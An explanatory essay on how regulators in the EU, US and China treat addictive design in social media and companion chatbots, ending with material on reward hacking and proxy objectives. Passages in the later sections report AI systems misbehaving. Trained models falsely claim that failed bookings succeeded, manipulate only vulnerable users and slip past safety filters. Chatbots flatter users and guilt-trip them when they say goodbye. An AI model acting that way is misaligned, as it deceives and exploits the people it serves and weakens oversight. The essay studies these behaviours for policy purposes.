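The European Commission has used the general duties in Articles 34 and 35 to challenge the design of TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. It announced preliminary findings against TikTok in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and against Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

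| | TikTok, February 2026 | Meta, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Features at issue | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications, highly personalized recommendations | The same |
| Evidence the company disregarded | Minors' use at night, how often users open the app | Minors' use at night, how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use |
| Weaknesses in its protections | Time tools are easy to dismiss; parental controls take time and skill | The same, even for time tools that are on by default for teenagers; health advice sits on a separate page |
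| Changes the Commission wants | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks (including at night), adapt the recommender | Disable infinite scroll and autoplay by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" |

In both cases the Commission drew on the company's risk reports, internal data and documents, and answers to questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioral addiction.

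Night-time use and app openings are much easier to measure than compulsion, since a company has both in its logs. The Commission treated them as indicators in its announcements and set no number of minutes or openings at which use becomes compulsive. One advantage of such a standard is that an investigator can consider night-time use alongside other evidence, whereas a law that banned more than 20 minutes of use after midnight would catch a teenager talking to a friend in another time zone. The Commission also had less to prove, because it could fault TikTok for ignoring the figures without first establishing how many night-time users had lost control.

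The finding against Meta goes further than the one against TikTok because it calls for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender. That is a demand about the optimization target, but the announcement doesn't specify how much change, or what kind, would be enough. A token endorsement term would make a formula slightly less engagement-oriented without changing the order of A and B. Replacing sessions as the metric for tuning Instagram's weights could change a great deal, even if the formula kept all its terms.

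The Commission is unlikely to accept settings that users have to find and turn on themselves. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), incremental adjustments or optional controls might not be sufficient for TikTok. It puts TikTok's worldwide turnover in 2025 at more than €30 billion, so the maximum fine, 6% of turnover, would be more than €1.8 billion.

Both companies reject the findings. TikTok called them "categorically false" (Daher, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*, 2026). Meta said the Commission had overlooked significant steps to protect teenagers (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *European Commission issues preliminary finding*, 2026).

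### Whether the companies had fair warning

The objection that defeated Arkansas's ban on causing addiction has a counterpart in European law, where authorities may punish a company only under a law clear enough for the company to foresee what it had to do. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan argues that the findings against Meta may fail this test. He thinks the harm is real and action is overdue, but writes that a company could hardly have worked out from a duty to reduce systemic risks that it had to turn off autoplay by default.

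TikTok and Meta did have some warning. The recitals mention behavioral addiction and say that platforms may need to "correct the criteria used in their recommendations". In December 2023 the European Parliament passed a resolution on addictive design that named endless scrolling and autoplay. TikTok added its own category for online well-being the following year. But the resolution also said that EU law didn't yet deal with addictive design sufficiently, so a company could reasonably object that it couldn't have been expected to find a ban on autoplay in that law.

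The findings on risk assessment are easier to defend than the demands for redesign. The act plainly requires a large platform to consider risks to well-being, so a company that ignored its own data on children's use at night can't easily claim to be surprised by the findings. It is much less certain which remedy would have been "effective."

Companies may also argue that the changes interfere with their freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. X made this argument about its blue verification checks, which the Commission considered misleading. As Isola describes, the Commission rejected the argument in 2025 because it judged the restriction lawful, necessary and proportionate. A recommender is much more central to a social media business than a checkmark, so Meta would have a stronger case that the changes are disproportionate, though the Commission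 could answer that a recommender also poses a greater risk.

The X decision came about seventeen months after the preliminary findings in that case. At that pace, TikTok would receive a final decision around July 2027 and Meta around December 2027, and appeals could take years more. Verfassungsblog suggests that the Commission may prefer to negotiate. The act lets a company offer binding commitments, which can end a case without a fine. The commitments would establish what that company had to do, but other platforms would learn little about their own obligations, and no court would have considered what the law requires.

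Morgan would rather the Commission first wrote guidelines on addictive design after a public consultation, as it did for minors. The act allows it to issue such guidelines. In July 2026 the Commission was also preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design.

Kaplow's argument gives some support to this sequence, in which a regulator starts with a standard and writes rules once the same questions recur. Infinite scroll and autoplay appear in both findings, so there is a good case for a rule that settles their status for all companies. The standard would still be useful for designs the rules don't list. In February 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into the online shop Shein, partly over a system that rewards customers' activity with points. New York's definition of an "addictive feed" was written for feeds of users' posts and wouldn't cover a shop's loyalty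 scheme.

### The Los Angeles verdict

In the United States, a person who believes a platform harmed them can sue under ordinary negligence law, without waiting for a statute on addictive design. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded $6 million to the young woman who had sued them.

A California plaintiff who alleges negligence has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that this failure was a substantial factor in causing it. The harm does not have to be a condition listed in a diagnostic manual. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes the two companies as liable for harming a woman's health by designing their services to be addictive, so "addictive" there refers to the design rather than to her injury.

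Evidence about whether social media addiction exists can still matter in such a trial, but a plaintiff can win without settling that dispute. A defendant can argue that heavy use was only a habit, or that the plaintiff's depression came first. Jurors then decide what happened to one person, which is a narrower question than whether psychiatrists should recognize a new disorder.

In June a California judge refused to overturn the verdict. Such a ruling normally means that the jury had enough evidence for its conclusion, whether or not the judge would have reached the same one.

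### What one person's case can prove

Jurors can hear about a plaintiff's sleep, schooling, family and earlier health, so they can examine an individual almost as closely as a clinician does. They still have to decide whether the product caused the harm, and it is very hard to establish small effects across a large population from one person's case.

In the earlier invented example, a feature raised the rate of a disorder from 2.0% to 2.1%, causing 10,000 of 210,000 cases. If a patient's own history gave no further evidence, the chance that the feature caused that patient's disorder would be about 5%. A civil plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so on the statistics alone all 210,000 would lose, including the 10,000 whom the feature harmed. The odds would favor a plaintiff only if the feature more than doubled the rate, to above 4%.

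A lawsuit usually concerns a whole product, which may have a much larger effect than one feature, and evidence about the plaintiff can strengthen or weaken the case. A girl who slept well until she opened an account has a stronger case than the average effect on users would suggest. But lawsuits will tend to miss widespread harms that are small for each user. The EU's procedure is better suited to those harms because the Commission can act on a risk to the population without identifying who was harmed.

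A verdict also gives other companies little guidance. It doesn't bind the next jury, and jurors don't publish their reasons. Meta and Google learned that the design of their products had cost them $6 million, but not whether a different ranking objective would have saved them. The Commission at least named infinite scroll and autoplay. When judges publish reasons for their decisions, a standard can gradually become something like a rule. Jury verdicts have this effect only indirectly, when an appeals court rules on them or when the threat of more verdicts leads to a settlement with specific terms, like the one Meta reached with the states in August.

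### About 2,400 more lawsuits

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected an attempt by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap to stop some 2,400 federal lawsuits over addictive design. The companies argued that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, also protects them from the claim that they failed to warn people about addictive design. The judges didn't decide whether it does (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). They held that the appeal had come too early and that the companies would have to wait until after trial. The first trials brought by school districts are due to begin in February 2027.

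Different juries may judge the same design differently. Suppose each jury has a 60% chance of finding for the plaintiff on the same evidence. Two juries deciding separately would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and in those cases one plaintiff would receive millions of dollars while another with the same injury would receive nothing.

Companies face a different kind of uncertainty because they are defending many suits at once. If all 2,400 went to trial with the same 60% chance and each successful plaintiff won $6 million, the companies could expect to lose about 1,440 cases and pay $8.6 billion between them. If the juries decided independently, there would be a 95% chance of a total between roughly $8.4 billion and $8.9 billion. The real total will depend on settlements, appeals and much more varied claims. But a company can roughly estimate what a design will cost, even when it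 can't predict a single verdict, once there have been enough trials to show how juries tend to decide, and so far there have been only a few.

A company that did know would have a financial reason to keep a feature that earned more than the expected damages. Many people who are harmed never sue, which lowers those damages. Punitive damages, which juries can add to punish especially bad conduct, partly make up for this.

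The Section 230 question is harder to plan for because it could affect a large share of the suits in the same way. If a higher court eventually accepted the companies' argument, the ruling could end many claims at once, however careless the designs had been. If the court rejected the argument, the companies could still be sued over designs they had believed Section 230 protected, including some they chose years before any court had ruled on the question.

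## Laws that forbid a design aim, and their extension to chatbots

A few laws directly address what a company built its product to achieve, which a jury doesn't have to decide to find the company careless. China forbids companies from making dependence an objective of a humanlike chatbot, and the European Union bans certain AI systems that have the "objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behavior. These provisions come closer to outlawing an optimization target than feed definitions or time limits do. To enforce them, an authority needs evidence of the company's aim, unless proof of a harmful effect is enough.

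### China's rule on recommendations that lead to addiction

China has had a provision of this kind since March 2022. Article 8 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, as translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), bans algorithmic models that violate the law or ethics, "such as by leading users to addiction or excessive consumption". Another article forbids companies from using recommendations to lead minors to online addiction.

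The rules don't define addiction, and "leading users to" it could describe a purpose or a result. Article 8 also requires companies to check their models, data and "application outcomes" regularly. This favors the broader reading, which covers results, because a company required to check outcomes can't easily claim that it never looked at them.

An official trying to prove a purpose would probably begin with the company's own statements, but inspectors would learn more from the metrics that decide which changes get launched, as Instagram's use of sessions showed. Providers must publish the "purposes and motives" of their algorithms. A company that ranks videos by predicted watch time could sincerely say its purpose is to help people find videos they like, which is what the company in Kleinberg's model believes. Providers able to influence public opinion must also file a self-assessment within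 ten working days of launch, and officials can inspect their systems and demand data and technical help.

If no other law sets a penalty, a company that breaks Article 8 gets a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, officials must suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $15,000).

### Dependence as a "service objective"

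China's measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, are more explicit about aims. They cover services that simulate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style to provide "continuous emotional interaction" (translated in Geopolitechs, *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, 2026). They exempt customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools that don't involve such interaction.

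Article 10 forbids providers from adopting any of three "service objectives": replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology, and inducing addiction and dependence. The December 2025 draft called these design goals. "Service objectives" may be the wider term, since it could include a growth target that managers set after engineers finish the design. Under either wording, a company could break the rule without making anyone dependent.

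A company could also seek engagement without admitting that it seeks dependence. *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper from Meta, openly states the aim of increasing how often and how much people talked to the company's AI characters. A Chinese company with the same goals could argue that it wanted popular characters, not dependent users. The measures contain no test for distinguishing these aims.

Article 8(5) concerns conduct and its results, but readers differ on what it requires. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation, describes a single chain of events in which a provider caters to users excessively, the users become emotionally dependent or addicted as a result, and their real relationships suffer. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) presents dependence and damaged relationships as alternatives. A widower without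 close friends who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day may be dependent on it, but he has few relationships for it to damage, so the first reading might not protect him.

"Excessively catering" has no threshold either. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article by two legal scholars at Xiamen University, describe catering as a choice that companies build into a product to lengthen visits and bring users back. On this view, the design itself is some evidence of the aim. But they find "emotional interaction", which determines what the measures cover, too vague. They suggest looking for four signs:

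- conversations that continue over time
- replies adapted to the particular user
- responses that go beyond the task into comfort or companionship
- a main purpose of building a relationship rather than completing a task

A service wouldn't need all four. A writing assistant that remembers a user's divorce and keeps asking how she is coping might show the first three, even though nobody designed it as a companion.

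Officials will have limited evidence of dependence. A provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches a service, changes it significantly, or reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers matters such as training data, time spent on the service, users' ages and the handling of emergencies but, as Just Security points out, has no separate category for emotional dependence. An official might infer dependence from long hours of use, but time alone couldn't distinguish the cooking lessons from the prank clips.

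### How Chinese companies complied

段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, that the measures target improper manipulation through simulated emotion, not emotional expression or humanlike characters as such. The biggest companies still chose to remove user-created personas. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 166 million, announced in early July that they would shut them down. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on June 30. Some users mourned personas they had modeled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved.

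A company can easily show an inspector that it has removed a feature, but it would struggle to show that it no longer aims to make users dependent. This may be why a ban on an objective led companies to withdraw a whole type of product. Companion chat remained available in China, though, because smaller apps kept running and ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app.

Officials can order a company to stop providing a service, which was probably a bigger worry than the fines. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm.

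Other duties in the measures apply regardless of anyone's aim. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. They must remind all users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by prolonging the conversation.

### Objective or effect in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines banned manipulation by both the technique an AI system uses and its consequences. Article 5(1)(a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the objective or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be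 reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to Evans and Nance's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*, the ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and carries penalties of up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behavior. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers later added "effect", so an authority doesn't have to prove that a company meant to distort anyone's decisions. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the Commission's guidelines apply it even if the company intended no harm. They make an exception if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it.

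Suppose a woman tells her AI companion at midnight that she is going to bed. It replies that it will be lonely without her, and she stays another hour. The reply is arguably manipulative, and it led her to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made. One night of lost sleep is unlikely to count as significant harm, but a year of them might, since the guidelines consider duration, cumulative effects and the person's vulnerability. An authority would still need a plausible causal link from the replies to her behavior and from her behavior to the harm. The guidelines also allow emotional appeals that are transparent and accurate, so the company could answer that the app openly presents itself as an AI.

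A neighboring clause bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports an example from the guidelines, a game that gives children "personalised and unpredictable rewards" to encourage compulsive use. This comes close to describing an engagement objective. A lonely adult doesn't belong to any of the listed groups, so a case about such a user would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

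Two hypothetical companies illustrate what each provision would cover. The first plans to make users need its chatbot more than they need their friends, but the chatbot is dull and nobody becomes attached to it. The second wants only to satisfy its customers, but its chatbot learns to flatter them and some of them stop seeing their friends.

| Provision | Planned dependence that never happens | Dependence that nobody planned |
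|---|---|---|
| China, Article 10 | Violation | No violation, unless officials infer the aim from the result |
| China, Article 8(5) | Probably no violation | Violation, if excessive catering caused it |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Violation only if the chatbot uses a banned technique and significant harm is likely | Violation if the flattery counts as manipulative and the harm is significant, unless the incidental exception applies |

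China's aim clause and results clause together cover both companies, at least on paper. The AI Act could apply to either company, but an authority would have to prove much more.

### What American companion laws forbid

American states mostly regulate companion chatbots without mentioning an objective. 辛 (2026) compares Chinese and American policy in *价值嵌入与程序防御* and describes the American approach as treating AI as a neutral tool. Under this approach, users decide what relationship to have with the AI, and the law intervenes only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide.

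California's SB 243, signed in 2025, fits that description. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have procedures for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break.

An early version of the bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement, use or responses. Legislators removed that clause. Josh Becker, one of the senators who introduced the bill, told TechCrunch in September 2025 that the amended version addressed the harms without requiring anything that was technically infeasible or just created paperwork. He was commenting on the whole bill, but the removed clause would have been hard to apply. Almost any chatbot gives unpredictable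 rewards, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and some of its replies are better than others, and a chatbot that teaches languages encourages more use when it tells a student to practice again tomorrow.

Another California bill, AB 1064, came even closer to naming an objective. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain behavior, such as optimizing engagement in a way that overrode their safety guardrails. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, warning that such broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors. The "foreseeably capable" test is very demanding because a company could fail it even if it never aimed for the behavior and the behavior never occurred.

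Washington and Oregon instead list tactics in laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Just Security notes that both laws restrict tactics such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. Washington's HB 2225 uses the term "manipulative engagement techniques" for methods that draw a user into an emotional relationship with the chatbot or prolong one. Its examples include prompting a child to come back for companionship, praising a child excessively to foster attachment, and acting hurt or lonely when the child wants to leave.

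Some of these tactics are much easier to check than others. Whether praise is meant to foster attachment depends on the developer's aim, but anyone can see in a transcript whether a chatbot acted hurt when the user said goodbye. If a chatbot did this in 1% of goodbyes, an inspector who posed as a 15-year-old and said goodbye 300 times would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99^300).

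In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School ran a test of this kind on 1,200 goodbyes across popular companion apps. Roughly two-fifths drew a manipulative reply, such as one that tried to make the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss. One app, designed to support wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies, so a companion chatbot can work without them. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did.

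China's rule on leaving a conversation would probably cover many of these replies for users of any age. Washington's rule would cover the replies in which the chatbot acts hurt, but only for minors. Neither rule would require proof that the company had planned the replies, and the Harvard study couldn't establish that it had.

### An aim that nobody wrote down

Laws written for social media fit chatbots poorly. Chatbots have no feed whose inputs legislators could restrict and no endless scroll to switch off. A chatbot's replies aren't other users' posts, so New York's definition of an "addictive feed" wouldn't cover them. A chatbot's tendency to respond in certain ways may keep people talking, and a developer can create that tendency through training without knowing it.

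In their 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models, including a version of Meta's Llama 3, to earn good ratings from users simulated by a language model. The conversations included therapy-style chats, booking requests, advice on personal decisions and questions about politics. The models learned harmful ways to earn approval. When a booking failed, for example, a model might tell the user that it had succeeded.

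In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation. The model learned to recognize those users and manipulate them, while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. To see why training can produce this result, suppose ordinary users rate honest replies 0.7 and manipulative ones 0.3, while vulnerable users rate honest replies 0.5 and manipulative ones 0.9.

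| Behavior | Average rating from 98% ordinary and 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.696 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.312 |
| Manipulates only the vulnerable users | 0.704 |

The last strategy scores slightly higher than the others, and training that rewards high ratings can produce it. A regulator who read 100 conversations chosen at random would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98^100).

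Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behavior by adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad examples. These measures sometimes worked, but sometimes the manipulation became subtler. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect it. The simulated users may have been easier to manipulate than real people are, so the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial products.

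The training objective in the experiment was high ratings, which a company could truthfully describe as user satisfaction, so Article 10 of China's measures would be hard to apply. Even a law that named user ratings could leave a company free to train on a substitute with much the same effect.

OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a real example of an unplanned tendency. By OpenAI's own account, the update did well in automated tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no launch test specifically for flattery, and it released the update.

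Under the AI Act, OpenAI could have argued that the flattery was incidental and that the company had withdrawn the update within days. An authority could have replied that a company training on users' ratings should have tested for flattery. The model's excessive catering to users fits the description in China's Article 8(5) well, but few people would have become dependent or lost friends because of it in a few days.

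Myra Cheng and colleagues later tested for such effects directly in a 2026 *Science* paper, which 董 and 汪 cite. They found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the model's replies more highly and were more willing to use it again.

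These results resemble the chain in Article 8(5), in which catering to users leads to repeated use and then to worse relationships. The experiments measured what people intended to do after brief conversations, not whether they became dependent. But a regulator could use the same method to compare two versions of a chatbot without first establishing what their developers intended.

### What developers publish about their aims

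Some developers deny trying to maximize engagement. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave ChatGPT having done what they came for. It added that it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. Meta tunes Instagram's feed with a similar metric. People may return to a chatbot because it is useful or because they have come to depend on it.

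In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, that discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the chatbot. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the document around five values, including human agency and care. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about engagement. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is, and should encourage only reliance that the user would endorse on reflection.

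Anthropic's standard is close to the test that Allcott and colleagues propose for addictive features, which is whether users would choose a feature in advance. It suits a user who relies on Claude for code and doesn't want to learn programming. But a statement of principles doesn't include the rewards used in training or the metrics used to approve a new model, and a regulator would need both to find out whether the company follows its principles.

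OpenAI has also published estimates of emotional reliance, which it defines as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This definition resembles the clinicians' requirement of functional impairment. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be 1.2 million of its about 800 million weekly users.

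False alarms could far outnumber true cases, as with questionnaires for a rare disorder. A detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of the other users would produce about 8 million false alarms. Human judgment is also uncertain, since clinicians who assessed the model's replies in sensitive conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

The company reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. This is evidence that developers can change the behavior once they define and test for it. But the test measured the model's replies, not whether fewer people became dependent.

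In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

In a randomized trial published in 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or voice and in different kinds of conversation. Across the groups, those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialize less. But participants chose how long to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The researchers also didn't compare models trained for different objectives, so the trial can't show whether training on user feedback makes people more dependent.

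## What can be proved about forbidding an objective

A company can often pursue a forbidden objective under another description, in which case China's ban on making dependence a "service objective" would accomplish little. In any hour, for example, the minutes a user spends watching and the minutes spent away add up to 60. If a law forbade only "maximizing minutes watched," a company could write "minimize minutes away" instead and change nothing else.

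This works only if the hour is fixed. If the clock stopped when the user closed the app, there would be no minutes away to count, and the rewritten formula would give the system nothing to optimize.

### Different formulas for the same behavior

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how far such rewriting can go. They studied systems that move from one state to another, as a session moves from post to post, and collect a reward at each step. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Then, for each step from a state s to the next state s′, add this term to the reward:

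F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which behavior is best, in any environment and for any choice of potentials. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves the best behavior unchanged. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other added term can change it. If γ is 1, so that later rewards count in full, the proof also requires that the process is certain to end and that the final state has a potential of zero.

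In the proof, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once over a whole session without discounting, leaving only a constant that depends on where the session began. "Minutes away" is an example, with the minutes left in the hour as the potential. Each minute lowers the potential by one, so a minute watched earns 0 instead of 1 and a minute away earns −1 instead of 0.

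A less obvious rewriting uses a fixed prediction of how many more minutes the user will stay. Suppose that the prediction is 20 at the start of a session, and that the system can show either of two one-minute videos:

| Video | Predicted minutes left afterwards | Reward for minutes watched | Reward after adding the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppies | 19 | 1 | 1 + 19 − 20 = 0 |
| Tax advice | 12 | 1 | 1 + 12 − 20 = −7 |

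The company could describe the new formula as a penalty for disappointing videos. Yet the total for a session is always the minutes watched minus 20, so the best strategy is still to keep the user watching for as long as possible. Engineers might choose this potential without meaning to hide anything. In a lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) points out that using a good estimate of future reward as the potential makes learning easier.

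Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment that shows the problem with other additions to the reward. Researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. With a potential, riding away would have subtracted the reward added on the approach. A bonus for each return visit has the same flaw, since a system that loses nothing when users leave can gain by splitting one long visit into several.

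A regulator with both formulas could detect a disguise of this kind. Without discounting, a potential-based term must add up to zero over any path that returns to its starting state. A law could then treat every formula that passes this test as the forbidden one. The regulator would need the formulas, though, because it could infer much less from behavior.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) derives what an observer with unlimited data could infer about a reward function. If a system always acts optimally, the observer learns which actions are best in each situation but not by how much, so every reward function with the same best actions remains possible. The observer can infer more if the system makes mistakes in a known pattern, where mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Even then, the observer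 can't detect an added potential, or a change that moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the action's average reward.

Two hypothetical systems decide whether to send a notification, and each loses 2 points for every one it sends. The first earns 10 points if the user returns. The second earns 5 points for sending the notification, whatever the user does. While half of all notifications bring the user back, both systems earn an average of 5 points per notification, before the 2-point loss, and keep sending. If users grow tired of notifications and only 10% return, the first system would earn an average of 1 point, less than it loses by sending, so it stops. The second keeps sending. An inspector who had watched both systems before the return rate fell couldn't have predicted this difference.

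Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. When rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward function that fits everything a system did in one environment may predict almost entirely incorrectly what the system will pursue when the environment changes.

### Forbidding minutes and getting visits

A company needn't preserve an objective exactly to keep most of its effects. Suppose a law forbids choosing a feed by the minutes it produces, and the company chooses by return visits instead. It has five versions to compare:

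| Version | Minutes a day | Visits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 4 |
| 2 | 34 | 5 |
| 3 | 40 | 5 |
| 4 | 46 | 7 |
| 5 | 50 | 9 |

The correlation between minutes and visits is 0.94, and version 5 has the most of both, so the company obeys the law and launches the feed it would have launched anyway. Then an engineer proposes a sixth version, which sends so many notifications that people open the app 12 times a day for two minutes each. This version has the most visits but only 24 minutes of use, and adding it to the table lowers the correlation to −0.12. The ban has now changed the product, but users may not be better off if they can't go an hour without checking the app.

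Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the quantity it stands for. When a system can choose among all possible ways of behaving, including random mixtures, almost no proxy is unhackable. The proxy must either rank every behavior exactly as the true goal does, or one of the two quantities must be constant. When the system has only a finite list of options, useful unhackable pairs do exist, such as minutes and visits for the first five versions.

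The theorem is of little help to a regulator. It implies that minutes and visits must rank some feeds differently, so a company that maximizes visits can always point to an imaginable feed that would get more visits than another but fewer minutes. That is a poor defense if both measures rank the feeds the company would really launch in the same order.

A later definition may suit lawmakers better. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) judges a proxy against an existing system, called the base policy. The proxy may correlate well with the true goal under the base policy, but it fails if optimizing it breaks that correlation and leaves the true goal worse off than under the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the earlier one and proves that its own method of correcting a reward function avoids this weaker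 kind of failure. A regulator could use such a definition by naming a reference feed and a measure of harm, without claiming that the company's objective agrees with users' interests in every possible case.

### What an incomplete objective leaves out

Legislators might try to make a formula harmless by striking its worst terms. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied objectives that leave out some of what people value. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

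Their first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could still lower a missing attribute a little to raise one that the objective includes.

The second theorem concerns how bad the result can be. If an attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes overall value below any given level. This holds if and only if a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.

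One of their examples is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The table extends this example by setting a minimum of zero for each attribute and counting only the last three as value to users:

| What the system maximizes | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Value to users |
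|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the starting feed) | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 15.6 |
| Revenue and quality | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Quality only, after a ban on revenue | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Quality, diversity and well-being | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 17.3 |

The ban on revenue helps users, but they are still worse off than with the starting feed. The theorem is about harm from what an objective leaves out, and a list of forbidden terms can only remove terms, not add them. Such a ban therefore can't protect diversity or well-being if the remaining formula doesn't include them. This doesn't mean that the ban is useless or that it must make matters worse.

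The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks the second theorem is weaker than it seems. In one of his examples, two attributes start at 2 each, for a total of 4. Maximizing the first raises it to about 4.25 and drives the second to zero. People end up slightly better off because the second attribute can't fall below zero. The theorem's condition also excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although maximizing a proxy can clearly do harm in those cases too.

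Neth proposes a simpler condition. If an attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's, then optimizing the proxy will eventually make things worse. The recommender meets this condition because, with well-being at zero, users can get at most 14.1 from the other two attributes, less than the 15.6 they started with. To apply the condition to sleep, a legislator could ask whether any improvement in a feed would make up for users losing nearly all of their sleep.

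These results concern the long run. If the system moves from the starting feed by raising revenue and quality together, and lowers the other two attributes equally, the total of all four rises from 17.6 to 20 before it falls to 14.1. A company that stopped early enough would have improved things by its own measure, but the theorems don't establish when it would have to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the objective at regular intervals, or preventing the system from affecting attributes the objective leaves out. Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, so they may not know what to revise or protect. He thinks it more realistic to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse overall.

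### Why mentioning everything may not be enough

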